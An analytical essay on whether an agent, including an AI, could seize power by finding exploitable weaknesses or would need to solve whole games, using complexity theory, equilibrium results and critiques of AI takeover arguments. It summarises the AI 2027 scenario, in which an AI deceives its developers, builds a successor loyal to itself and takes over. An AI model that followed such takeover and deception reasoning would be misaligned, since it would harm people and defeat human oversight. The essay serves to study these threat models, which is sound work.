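# Whether seizing power requires solving games or only finding exploitable weaknesses

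## Solving a game and finding a weakness

One school of thought argues that even a very capable agent could not take control of a society that did not want it to. A society contains many parties who plan and respond to one another, and planning against all of them at once would take more computation than any computer could do, so intelligence alone would not be enough to gain control. The usual reply is that an attacker can look for one flaw that is good enough and leave the rest of the problem unsolved. Both positions draw on game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect one another, and complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem takes. Much of the disagreement depends on what those two fields mean by "solve" and "hard".

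Seizing power here means gaining control of a state or society against parties who would resist. The attacker is the party trying to gain control, which could be a group of officers, a ruling party, a company or an AI system. The defenders are those trying to stop it. The definition excludes damage without control. Emptying a central bank's accounts, for example, does great harm but does not by itself make anyone obey the thief. The definition also excludes control that everyone concerned accepts, such as control won in a fair election.

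### Games, equilibria and best responses

In mathematics, a game is any situation in which several players make choices and each player's result depends on what the others choose. A strategy is a plan that covers every situation a player might face, and it may leave some choices to chance. A payoff is a number that measures how well a player does. A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss, as in chess or two-player poker. In a general-sum game, the players' interests partly overlap, as they do in nearly all of politics.

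Solving a game means computing an equilibrium, or a strategy that does as well as possible against any opponent. An equilibrium, also called a Nash equilibrium, is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A best response only has to earn the most possible against one particular opponent's strategy.

In a two-player zero-sum game, these last two are equivalent. Every equilibrium gives a player the same average payoff, called the value of the game, and a player who uses an equilibrium strategy gets at least that value on average whatever the opponent does. Exploitability measures exactly how flawed any other strategy is. It is the amount a best-responding opponent gains against that strategy beyond the value of the game.

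The guarantee does not carry over to general-sum games, or to games with three or more players. For example, two garrison commanders may each mostly want to end up on the same side as the other. Both staying loyal is an equilibrium, and so is both joining a plot. A commander who stays loyal while the other joins the plot gets the worst result available, even though each followed an equilibrium strategy. Since a struggle for power looks more like this than like chess, exploitability has no exact counterpart there. A looser term is "weakness", meaning a flaw in a defender's strategy, software or institutions from which an attacker can profit.

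### Rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. In equilibrium, both players choose each move a third of the time. Against someone who does that, every move wins, draws and loses equally often, so no strategy earns more than 0 on average, and 0 is the value of the game. The equilibrium player can't lose on average, but also averages exactly 0 against everybody, including opponents who play badly.

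Now suppose the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. The three possible replies earn, per round:

- paper: 1/2 − 1/4 = 0.25
- rock: 1/4 − 1/4 = 0
- scissors: 1/4 − 1/2 = −0.25

The best response is to play paper every time, and the opponent's exploitability is 0.25. Finding this took three subtractions and did not require knowing what the equilibrium was, or that there was one.

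Exploiting the rock-heavy player requires knowing their habits, and learning those by observation takes many rounds. Over ten rounds, they play rock about five times, while an equilibrium player would play it three or four times, and luck often produces a gap that small. Over a hundred rounds, the counts are about fifty and thirty-three, a gap that luck almost never produces. An attacker who gets only one attempt cannot learn this way and must get the information elsewhere.

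A player who always plays paper can also be exploited. An opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win 1 a round, four times what paper was earning. A more careful attacker could play paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third, which earns about 0.17 a round and risks losing at most 0.33. How much this risk matters depends on whether the other side can retaliate, and it often can when a plot fails.

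Defenders also face a difficulty that game theorists call commitment, which means fixing a strategy that the opponent can observe before responding. A published constitution is a commitment, and so is a program already installed on a million machines. How much commitment hurts the defender depends on what is fixed. In rock-paper-scissors, a player can safely announce a plan to choose each move at random a third of the time, but a player who has to announce each move beforehand will lose every round to an opponent who plays the winning reply.

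### Good enough

The attacker who plays paper and stops thinking is doing something close to what Herbert Simon called satisficing. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) described a decision-maker who has to search for options because they aren't given in advance. This person forms some idea of how good an option ought to be and takes the first one that meets it. Simon contrasted this search for a satisfactory choice in a more realistic world with simplifying the world until the best choice can be computed. He thought neither approach was better in general.

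Simon had worked out this idea in 1955, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, starting from the max-min rule of classical game theory. Under that rule, a player assumes the worst result that could follow each option, then picks the option whose worst result is best. This requires putting a value on every outcome. Simon instead sorted outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and looked for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. A chess player can look for a "good" move instead of the "best" one by picking a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position and checking the opponent's replies. If some reply spoils the win, the player tries another move. Simon tried this on two positions. There were roughly 10^24 legal continuations over the next sixteen moves, eight by each side, but the method required examining fewer than 100.

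That is a huge saving, and it is the best short argument that an attacker need not solve the game. But Simon attached conditions to it. The shortcut works in chess if a player can recognise a good share of the won positions on sight, but it fails wherever winning positions look just like losing ones. The searcher must still consider the opponent's replies, though only to the moves under consideration, and a satisfactory option may not exist.

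Simon's searchers deal with that last problem by lowering their standards. Someone selling a house who gets no offer at the hoped-for price eventually accepts less. An attacker who wants to control a country mostly can't do this, because settling for a ministry, even if it satisfied the attacker, wouldn't be power in the sense used here.

### What "hard" means

A method runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Suppose a plotter wants to know which officers in an army trust each other. Asking about every pair takes 4,950 questions for a hundred officers and 19,900 for two hundred, so doubling the number of officers roughly quadruples the work. Checking every possible group of officers takes *exponential time*, because each added officer doubles the number of groups. A hundred officers form about 10^30 groups.

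*P* is the class of yes-or-no questions that some method can answer in polynomial time. One example is whether a message can get from one officer to another through a chain of people who trust each other. A computer can mark everyone the first officer trusts, then everyone those people trust, and so on until it reaches the second officer or finds no new names.

*NP* is the class of problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, however long it took to find. Suppose the plotter wants ten officers who all trust one another. Checking ten given names takes 45 questions, one for each pair. Finding those ten among a hundred officers by brute force could require checking about 17 trillion groups. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the everyday example of a Sudoku puzzle, which is painstaking to fill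 in but takes seconds to check.

In late November 2026, it was still unknown whether P equals NP. Most computer scientists think they differ. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put his confidence at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), posted the day after AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI had proved an algebraic relative of the conjecture. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof "is not far". Opinion has moved quickly. In June, *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, forecast that neither a human nor a machine would find a proof in its author's lifetime.

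A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Finding a circle of mutually trusting officers is NP-hard when the required size of the circle grows with the army. So is 3-SAT, which asks whether a set of true-or-false variables can be assigned values that satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition mentions three of the variables. In this debate "hardness" usually has the weaker sense that no *known* method runs in polynomial time, and what people know can change in a week. If P and NP differ, an NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time method. Until October 2026, researchers who wanted a finer estimate of how long such a problem must take often made a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) states it as the claim that satisfiability takes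 exponential time in the worst case. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted the hypothesis with a method whose running time grows more slowly than any true exponential, though still faster than any polynomial. OpenAI announced another refutation at about the same time.

We can't directly infer what a computer can do in practice from growth rates or from refutations of claims about them. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm does nothing cleverer than try every possibility until there are at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. Basu and Sabin similarly point out that even a proof that P equals NP need not provide a shortcut fast enough to use.

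For an attacker, the most important distinction is between a problem's *worst case*, meaning its difficulty on the hardest instances, and its *average case*, meaning its difficulty on typical ones. NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If an army's officers came up through a few academies and classmates trust each other, a plotter can quickly pick ten names from one class list. The hard instances are armies where trust is scattered without a useful pattern, and an NP-hardness proof doesn't show how common those are. The distinction also matters to code-makers, because a cipher that resists attack for only a few keys is worthless. According to *Respect the P v NP Problem*, by June AI had already delivered most of the practical benefits that P = NP would bring, while codes remained unbroken. In November, Aaronson expected that some of the new algorithms would break codes now in use.

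Finding a good-enough solution is often easier than finding the best one, but for some problems even a very poor solution is hard to find. One example comes from the Unique Games Conjecture, which an OpenAI model proved in October 2026. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz describes it in a talk abstract reproduced by Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*. The input is a long list of equations, each fixing the difference between two unknowns in arithmetic on a clock with some large number of hours. Even when 99% of the equations can hold at once, finding values that satisfy 1% of them is NP-hard. This is again a worst-case result, and nobody has shown that a society resembles such a system of equations. But it does show that satisficing isn't always easy, so whether a usable weakness is easy to find has to be established for each kind of game.

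### The four claims

The thesis that computational hardness protects defenders little is really four claims joined together:

1. Solving the whole game is intractable.
2. Finding a usable weakness is much easier.
3. Defenders cannot remove weaknesses as cheaply as attackers find them.
4. The weaknesses that attackers find suffice for power.

The first looks like a concession to the other side, and one might think the thesis could do without it. Rock-paper-scissors suggests otherwise. There the game is easy to solve, for the defender as much as for anyone, and a defender who has solved it and plays the equilibrium leaves no weakness to find. Intractability gets in the way of the attacker's perfect plan, but it also denies defenders a perfect defence, and that is a large part of why one should expect weaknesses to be there at all. (In games of many players even a solved game might leave some,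 for the reason the two garrison commanders illustrate.)

The answer depends on the second claim, that finding a weakness takes less computation than solving the game. If it took as much, the sceptics would be right about the attacker's position. The chess example supports the claim, while the Unique Games result is a reason for caution. Attacks on superhuman Go programs are more direct evidence, but Go has one opponent and fixed rules, so they can't settle much about whether the claim holds for a country.

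The rock-heavy player shows what happens if the third claim fails. The flaw was easy to find, but it is just as easy to fix. The player can roll a die and play rock on 1 or 2, paper on 3 or 4, and scissors on 5 or 6. Against defenders like that, an attacker has an advantage for a few rounds and then loses it. If a single flaw is enough for an attack, the defender must close them all, as people who think attack has the advantage often say, and a defender who removes 99% of a thousand flaws still has ten. But an attack that needs five flaws in a row, each of which works four times in five, succeeds only about one time in three, and the defender can stop it by closing any one of the five.

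The fourth claim matters because a weakness can be real, easy to find and slow to fix, and still be worth only 0.25 a round. To seize power, the attacker has to turn the weakness into orders that soldiers, officials and power station operators follow, and keep them following while opponents look for a response.

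## Arguments that hard problems limit a power-seeker, and the replies

One well-known version of the argument from hardness is mostly about self-improvement and discusses power only at the end. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, published in early 2014, the science fiction writer Ramez Naam responds to some futurists' expectation that the first smarter-than-human AI would design a smarter one, which would design one smarter still, each in less time than the last. Naam thinks this is almost certainly wrong because most interesting problems are non-linear, so doubling the size of a problem much more than doubles the work. His example is chemistry, where researchers have modelled molecules on computers since the 1950s. A dollar now buys trillions of times more computing than it did then, yet exact modelling remains out of reach for anything with more than a few electrons. Even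 the fastest approximate methods need four times the work when the size of the problem doubles.

Naam then supposes that designing a mind is like that. By his figures, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one 40% more intelligent than itself, which could design one 19% more intelligent again, and the process would level off at twice the first AI's intelligence. These figures follow if the work needed to design an AI equals the square of its ability, and each designer can do 4 units of work per unit of its own ability. A team of ability 1 can then do 4 units, enough to build an AI of ability 2. That AI can do 8 units, enough for a successor of ability √8, or about 2.83. The successor can do 11.3 units, enough for 3.36. Ability never passes 4, because a designer of ability 4 can do 16 units, just enough to build its equal.

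The ceiling comes from giving each generation the same amount of time. A designer of ability 4 can still build one of ability 8, which takes 64 units, by working four times as long or on four times as many computers. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes this objection in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, and adds that improvement doesn't have to go on for ever to matter, as long as it stops above human ability. Nobody knows the right exponent. Hertling's friendly rebuttal, *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014), compared the question to Drake's equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several poorly known probabilities.

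Naam's argument about power rests more on numbers of people than on exponents. He argues that companies already have far more than human intelligence, and that Intel uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors without any runaway. The first smarter-than-human AI would not come close to equalling all the minds that went into building it, so he concludes that it wouldn't take over the world. This is a fair argument about out-inventing Intel but a weaker one about attacking it, since an attacker does not have to match the combined intelligence of everyone who works there.

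### Chaos and long plans

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make a case that hardly uses complexity classes. They assume that somebody will build an AI far better than people in many fields, and they accept for the sake of argument that it may have long-term goals of its own, but they doubt that it would dominate. Its opponents would be people with AI tools, which Barak and Edelman call "short-term AI". These systems produce things that people can judge on their own merits, such as a program or the design of a bridge. Nobody can judge a long-term strategy with confidence, however, until someone has carried it out. Their examples of what a takeover might require include raising money through many companies, winning political campaigns in several countries, and building laboratories without anyone noticing.

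Barak and Edelman mainly argue that extra intelligence helps less as plans get longer. A big numerical model beats simple rules at forecasting the weather a few days ahead, but far enough ahead it does no better than the seasonal average because small errors grow. If an error doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only ten days. They think societies behave similarly because they contain many people who are hard to predict and who react to one another. Past some horizon, they argue, the cleverest planner does no better than a defender using a rule of thumb.

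They add an argument about training. Suppose an AI learns by trial and error and gets a reward only at the end of a plan, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. After a hundred steps only about 0.6% of attempts have avoided one, so the system has very little to learn from. A chess program can return to the same position and try something else, but nobody can reset a country. (Companies have since used this kind of training well beyond games, so the obstacle is less absolute than it looked in 2022. The point about resetting a country still holds.)

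Barak and Edelman also cite data from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average man, while chief executives of companies with 250 or more employees scored only about 0.85 above. They argue that if raw information-processing were the key to leadership, one would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%. This is suggestive, but the same data also fit the view that intelligence helps in managing more people, since chief executives' scores rise with company size, from about 0.4 standard deviations at firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.6 at mid-sized ones and 0.85 at the largest. Differences among Swedish men are also weak evidence about a system that reads every message in a ministry at once.

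Barak and Edelman do expect AI to surpass people at hacking, which fits their theory because a break-in is a short task with a clear result. But they deny that an AI could combine the weaknesses it finds into control of a society, and they expect defenders to fix many of them before an AI can exploit them. Their remedy is for people with AI tools to write far more software that is formally verified, meaning mathematically proven to do what its specification requires.

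A reader raised the most important objection here in a comment under the essay. An AI needs only one plan that gives it a large advantage, the reader wrote, so Barak and Edelman must show that every such plan fails. This is logically right, but their argument from chaos does cover a whole class of plans at once, those that depend on forecasting the behavior of many people over a long time. It doesn't cover plans that are short or that don't require a forecast.

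### Gwern's reply, premise by premise

Replying to Naam and similar writers, Gwern breaks their reasoning into steps and thinks each one is doubtful or false. In Gwern's summary, they argue that most problems an intelligent agent has to solve are computationally hard, and that any agent can solve only small instances of them. On this view, the best agent will solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals, and the slightly larger rewards it gains will add up to little in the long run.

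The first link is mistaken because a problem that is hard in the worst case can be manageable in the cases people meet. Finding the shortest tour through a list of cities is NP-hard, yet researchers have solved an instance with 85,900 cities exactly. For a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, by 2007 they had found a route within 0.0474% of the best possible. Programs that plan sequences of actions routinely translate the task into a satisfiability problem, of which 3-SAT is the standard hard case. One such program found a plan involving nearly 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds.

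How far this reply goes depends on who picks the instance of the problem. Gwern mentions Quicksort, a popular sorting method that is fast on ordinary lists and slow on a few contrived ones. An attacker who knows that a website uses it can send contrived lists and bring the site to a halt. Defenders can also choose hard instances. Aaronson (2017), in *P =? NP*, a survey of that question, replies to the objection that good-enough solutions nearly always exist by saying that the whole field of cryptography is about making that false. Cryptographers choose keys at random from a family of problems in which nearly every instance is thought to be hard. But nobody has designed a chain of command that way, and an attacker can often choose among targets and so look for an easy instance.

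Satisficing helps for a related reason. In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson observes that people who explicitly ask for optimal solutions tend to run into the hard instances. Someone who accepts a good-enough solution will often avoid them.

Gwern's best reply on the question of power is probably that an agent can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that sees badly, for example, can follow barcodes on the floor. According to the documents that Edward Snowden leaked, the US National Security Agency seldom had to break ciphers mathematically. It intercepted computers in the post and altered them, tapped the private cables between data centres, obtained keys by legal order, and got a deliberately weakened method into use. Gwern concludes that the difficulty of the underlying mathematics is often "among the least of the factors" that decide whether a system is secure.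 Similarly, a plotter who can't predict how fifty garrison commanders will react might cut their telephone lines so that few of them hear the news in time.

Naam's side also assumes that the best agent can be only slightly ahead. Complexity theory ignores constant factors, which are differences in speed that don't depend on the size of the problem, and Gwern points out that careful programming, special chips and more computers can increase speed by several orders of magnitude. The benefit depends on how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. If the work grows with the square of the size, a thousand times more computing can handle a problem about 32 times larger. If the work doubles with every added variable, the same increase allows only ten more variables. Gwern's reply is therefore good against Naam's chemistry example but weak against problems that really are exponential.

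Finally, small advantages can add up, as Gwern illustrates with chess. Based on their ratings, the program Komodo in 2016 could expect to score about 94% in a single game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and about 99.8% over five-game matches. The advantage grows because the games are played one after another and Komodo needs to win only most of them. When every step has to succeed, as in the attack that needs five flaws in a row, the odds shrink instead. Ten steps with a 94% chance each will all succeed only 54% of the time. Compounding therefore helps an attacker who can build up money or influence over years without provoking a response, but it hurts one who needs every step to succeed in a single night.

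Aaronson put the general point in two sentences of the 2017 survey. If P differs from NP, that limits all digital computers and plausibly human brains too, so it gives neither side an edge. To defeat humanity, robots wouldn't need fast solutions to every NP problem. They would need only to be smarter than us, with "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us. (A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually works.)

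### Which replies reach Barak and Edelman

Most of these replies don't answer Barak and Edelman's argument. They never said that governing a country was NP-hard, so their argument doesn't depend on whether typical instances are easier than the worst ones or whether a complexity conjecture is false. Approximation doesn't help much either, because in a chaotic system a good approximation today becomes a bad one by next year. The arithmetic in the ten-day weather example also limits the benefit of extra speed. And Aaronson assumes what they dispute. They would agree that better heuristics win, but they think much better ones may not exist for long plans involving many people.

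An attacker can get around problems that are hard to predict by changing the problem from prediction to control. Gwern quotes a saying, usually attributed to John von Neumann, that people will predict whatever is stable and control whatever isn't. A cyclist corrects each wobble as it comes instead of forecasting the next ten minutes of them. An attacker could likewise make short moves and correct after each one, avoiding any plan that depends on what a parliament will do in two years.

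Correcting course, however, means acting, watching what happens and acting again, and each visible move gives defenders information and time. An attacker who keeps the plan secret meets less resistance but has to forecast more. Barak and Edelman's argument therefore holds in a narrower form, in which unpredictability forces a power-seeker either to finish quickly or to act where others can respond.

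### Testing two replies against the results of October 2026

Two of the replies to Naam make claims about mathematics, and AI systems tested both in October 2026.

The first claim is that an agent can always approximate a solution. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture shows sharp limits to this. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, it implies that for a whole range of optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than semidefinite programming does. This standard technique solves an easier, smoothed-out version of a problem and then rounds the answer. OpenAI's results also include direct proofs of this kind for individual problems, among them Max Cut.

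Max Cut is the problem of dividing a network into two parts so that as many links as possible run between them. For example, a government that fears its officers might want to post them to two distant bases, separating as many pairs of friends as it can. Tossing a coin for each officer separates half the pairs on average. A method that Michel Goemans and David Williamson published in 1995 is guaranteed to separate, on average, at least 87.8% of the best possible number. Guaranteeing 88% is now known to be NP-hard. This doesn't affect someone who is content with 87.8%, but for someone who needs 95% in every case, the approximate problem is as intractable as the exact one.

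Some problems stay hard even when a looser solution is allowed. *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, describes a result about colouring networks that Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students rushed out just before OpenAI's announcement. Suppose a conspiracy wants to divide its members into cells so that no two people who know each other share one, and suppose that three cells would be enough. Minzer and the students proved that finding a workable division is NP-hard even if the conspiracy can use a hundred cells, or any larger fixed number.

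The reply "approximate instead" is therefore false as a general rule, but Gwern's examples show why it often works. The new results are all about the worst case, and the network of acquaintances in a real conspiracy may be easier to divide. A real conspiracy that couldn't find its three cells could also change the problem again by dropping the two members who know everybody.

The other claim is that the hardness conjectures may be false, which Gwern ranks as the least important in practice of the possibilities he lists. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) provides a good test of this claim. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the textbook method takes time proportional to *n*² for *n* numbers. All-pairs shortest paths, or APSP, is the problem of finding the shortest route between every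 two points in a network, and its textbook method takes time proportional to *n*³ for *n* points. After decades of failing to do substantially better on either problem, researchers had adopted the hypothesis that nobody could. Anthropic's Claude found an algorithm that refutes both hypotheses, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP.

These are great discoveries, but they save very little work. Leaving constant factors aside, the new 3SUM method does about 1.7% less work on a list of a billion numbers, and it would halve the work only on a list of about 10^376. Neither problem was a safeguard anyway, since both could already be solved in polynomial time. The later refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis made as little practical difference. Anthropic's method, like OpenAI's, helps only on impossibly large problems, with more than 10^10000 variables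 according to *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026).

Hardness that nobody has proved now deserves less trust. Theorists had linked many problems by reductions, which are methods for turning one problem into another. If every 3SUM problem can be turned into a problem about triangles in networks, then the triangle problem must be at least as hard as 3SUM. Many people came to regard the triangle problem as "one of the most reliably hard problems" in the field, in the words of Alman and Vassilevska Williams. But a reduction is also an algorithm, so once Claude had a faster method for a lopsided version of the triangle problem, the same reductions produced faster methods for 3SUM, APSP and many other problems. The beliefs that these problems were hard had seemed to support each other, but they all proved wrong together because they depended on the same failure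 to find a faster method.

The exponents may also keep falling. Aaronson's 2017 survey notes that when the first polynomial method for a problem has a large exponent, later work often lowers it. The batch of OpenAI results that contained the Unique Games proof also included much faster algorithms for solving mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games, which are listed in *OpenAI Math Collection*, Fortnow's 2026 index of the results in theoretical computer science. In these games, players move a token around a network without end. (Computing a Nash equilibrium in general belongs to a different class of problems, PPAD.) A defender who relies on a problem being hard should therefore want a large margin, and should want to know whether the belief that it is hard rests on a proof or on a lack of progress.

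### A worked case: *AI 2027*

Arguments this general are easier to judge with a particular takeover in view. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed scenario that people commonly discuss. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month, and has two endings. In the ending where humanity loses, China steals one of the company's models, and the fear of losing the race shapes what follows. Staff find evidence that a later model, Agent-4, is working against them, but the company keeps using it. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company. Agent-5 makes itself indispensable to the company and the government. The American and Chinese AIs then negotiate a treaty that replaces them both with a shared system, Consensus-1, which serves the AIs rather than either country. Robots and factories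 multiply, and in 2030 the AI releases engineered germs that kill nearly everyone.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published *My response to AI 2027* in July 2025. His main complaint is that the AI's powers grow enormously in the scenario while everyone else's stay about the same. The scenario itself forecasts cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and Buterin argues that people with medicine that good would hardly be helpless against a germ a year later.

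| Step in the scenario | What it requires | Where Buterin expects defence to keep pace |
|---|---|---|
| China steals a model | A weakness in computer security | In the long run, since he thinks mature software security favours defenders |
| Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself | A weakness in oversight: staff can't check the work | His case does not rest on this step |
| Agent-5 wins the trust of officials | Predicting and persuading many people | If people have AI advisers of their own, running on their own machines |
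| Rival AIs agree on Consensus-1 | Two governments and their publics going along with it for years | If police and armed forces stay under separate, local control |
| The AI releases engineered germs | A weakness in public health | Filtered air, germ-killing ultraviolet light, constant testing, quickly made vaccines |

The theft, the disloyal successor and the germs all exploit weaknesses, and no theorem about hard games rules any of them out. Computational difficulty might be an obstacle in the middle of the plan, which has to survive about two years of contact with officials, rival states, journalists and voters. In *AI 2027*, the plan survives this period largely because those people don't adapt much, so the AI has little adaptation to predict. Buterin's objection is therefore close to Barak and Edelman's, although he argues from a list of defensive technologies and they argue from chaos.

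Buterin acknowledges that his optimism depends on three conditions. Consensus-1 must not control all the forces that provide physical security, be able to hack everyone else's defences all at once, or control information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves. He thinks the first condition could go either way. In the scenario, it has more or less failed before the germs appear, because governments have handed over so much by then. Defences such as air filters are of limited use if the attacker runs the company that maintains them. The early steps therefore matter more than the last one, and they are about trust and delegation, which a contest between attacking and defending technologies would do little to settle.

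Buterin's list would not reassure Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that the details of a takeover are unpredictable but its outcome is easy to predict. Someone who plays the best chess program can't say which moves will beat them but can be sure of losing. This is a serious answer to the argument from chaos. Not even the program can foresee a chess game thirty moves ahead, yet the stronger player still wins because it gains a little at each move. Unpredictability would make a contest even only if skill also stopped mattering at each step.

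The comparison leaves out the defender's own tools. Barak and Edelman note that teams of a person and a program could beat programs in the 1990s and 2000s, but that the person has probably been superfluous since. Even a superfluous person can hold their own with an equally strong program, unless that program is secretly working for the opponent. *AI 2027* takes that possibility seriously. Barak and Edelman mostly set it aside because they think AI built for short tasks would have no long-term goals that would lead it to betray its user. Much of the disagreement about whether humans with AI tools could hold off a power-seeking AI is about whether those tools would be loyal, which complexity theory doesn't address.

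In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a very different view from Yudkowsky and Soares. They expect AI to keep improving fast and to transform society, but they think that people and organisations, which change slowly, will set the pace of its effects. They call the resilience of society the most neglected defence. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Breaking into a computer is a checkable task, since the attacker knows at once whether it worked, while getting a country to obey is extremely open-ended.

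## Theorems on computing equilibria and exploiting opponents

Breaking into a computer and governing a country differ in how many opponents react and how much the attacker knows about them. Mathematicians have studied both factors in games with exact rules. Their theorems mostly support the claim that solving a whole game is intractable. Whether finding a usable weakness is much easier depends on the opponent. Exploiting a known, fixed strategy is very easy, but exploiting an opponent who remembers or learns can be harder than solving the game.

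### Which games computers can solve

Computers can solve two-player zero-sum games quickly by linear programming, which means maximizing a quantity subject to linear inequalities. A player with a perfect defence chooses each action with a probability that ensures the player earns at least *v* on average against every action of the opponent, where *v* is as large as possible. Rock-paper-scissors gives three such conditions, one for each opposing move. A game with a thousand actions on each side gives a thousand, which an ordinary computer can handle in seconds.

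Nobody has found a comparable method for games in general. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium, but his proof doesn't provide a fast way to find one. The theory of NP-hardness doesn't fit this problem well, because it is built around yes-or-no questions and the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes. In 1991 Christos Papadimitriou defined a separate class, *PPAD*, for searches of this kind, where a solution is certain to exist but may be hard to find.

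The standard PPAD problem is called End of the Line. Suppose a network has 2^100 members. Each gets messages from at most one other member and passes them to at most one, and a computer can quickly work out any member's contacts from their membership number. One known member passes messages on but gets them from nobody. The chain that starts there must end somewhere, because the network is finite and a loop would give the member where it closed one contact too many. The task is to find that end or either end of some other chain. Following the chain member by member always works, but it could take 2^100 steps. A problem belongs to PPAD if a computer can convert it into End of the Line in polynomial time, and it is PPAD-complete if a computer can also convert End of the Line into it in polynomial time.

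Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, confirmed that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, at first for games of four or more players. Others soon extended the result to three players. Chen, Deng and Teng, in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007), extended it to two, which many had expected to be easier. The proofs build a game whose players imitate the parts of a circuit. Roughgarden, in his lectures *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), describes every equilibrium of such a game as a gate-by-gate simulation of the circuit, so anyone who could find equilibria quickly could also quickly solve the end-of-the-line problem that defines PPAD. Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), calls the search for an equilibrium "as close to NP-complete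 as it could possibly be", given that an equilibrium always exists.

This is strong evidence of difficulty, but not proof. If P equals NP, all PPAD problems are easy, and they could turn out to be easy even if P and NP differ.

The result also has implications for how real defenders behave. In a shorter paper with the same title, Daskalakis and colleagues argue that in some games economic agents would take prohibitively long to reach an equilibrium. Traders or ministries adjusting to one another are in effect performing a computation, and if no computer can finish it quickly, they probably can't either. One should therefore expect large organisations to be out of equilibrium, with somebody able to gain by acting differently.

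A struggle for power in which one side gains whatever the other loses can be easy to solve, but only if each side acts as a single player. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that finding an equilibrium to within a small error is PPAD-complete for two players against two, even when payoffs are sums over pairs of players. A game between two plotters and two loyal commanders is therefore already hard to solve if the members of each side can't coordinate their random choices.

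### Approximate equilibria

A planner might accept an approximate equilibrium instead of an exact one. With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, an ε-approximate equilibrium is one in which no player can gain more than ε by switching alone. Finding one is still PPAD-complete if ε must shrink in proportion to one over a power of the game's size. For a fixed ε such as 0.05, Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that there is always an approximate equilibrium in which each player uses only about (log *N*)/ε² of *N* available actions. A computer can therefore find one by trying every mixture of that size.

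The running time is roughly *N* raised to the power (log *N*)/ε². This is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Even ignoring ε, it is still about 10^30 for a thousand actions.

Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that for some constant ε no method can do substantially better, assuming a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD, which states that End of the Line takes close to exponential time. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, used GPT-5.6 to extend the result to errors that shrink as the game grows. On similar assumptions, halving the error does quadruple the exponent.

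The original Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted in October 2026. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, point out that the new algorithms don't directly contradict its PPAD version, because they reduce the exponent only by factors so small that the PPAD version already allowed for them. The PPAD version is also unproved, though, so it could still be false.

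OpenAI has proved another of the assumptions, the PCP for PPAD conjecture, which *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) uses as a hypothesis. The conjecture concerns networks of simple gates that constrain one another's values. It states that finding values that satisfy all but a small fixed fraction of the gates, each to within a small fixed error, is still PPAD-hard. It was already known to imply that, in games where each player has two options and interacts directly with only three others, it is PPAD-hard to find strategies that nearly all players could gain little by changing.

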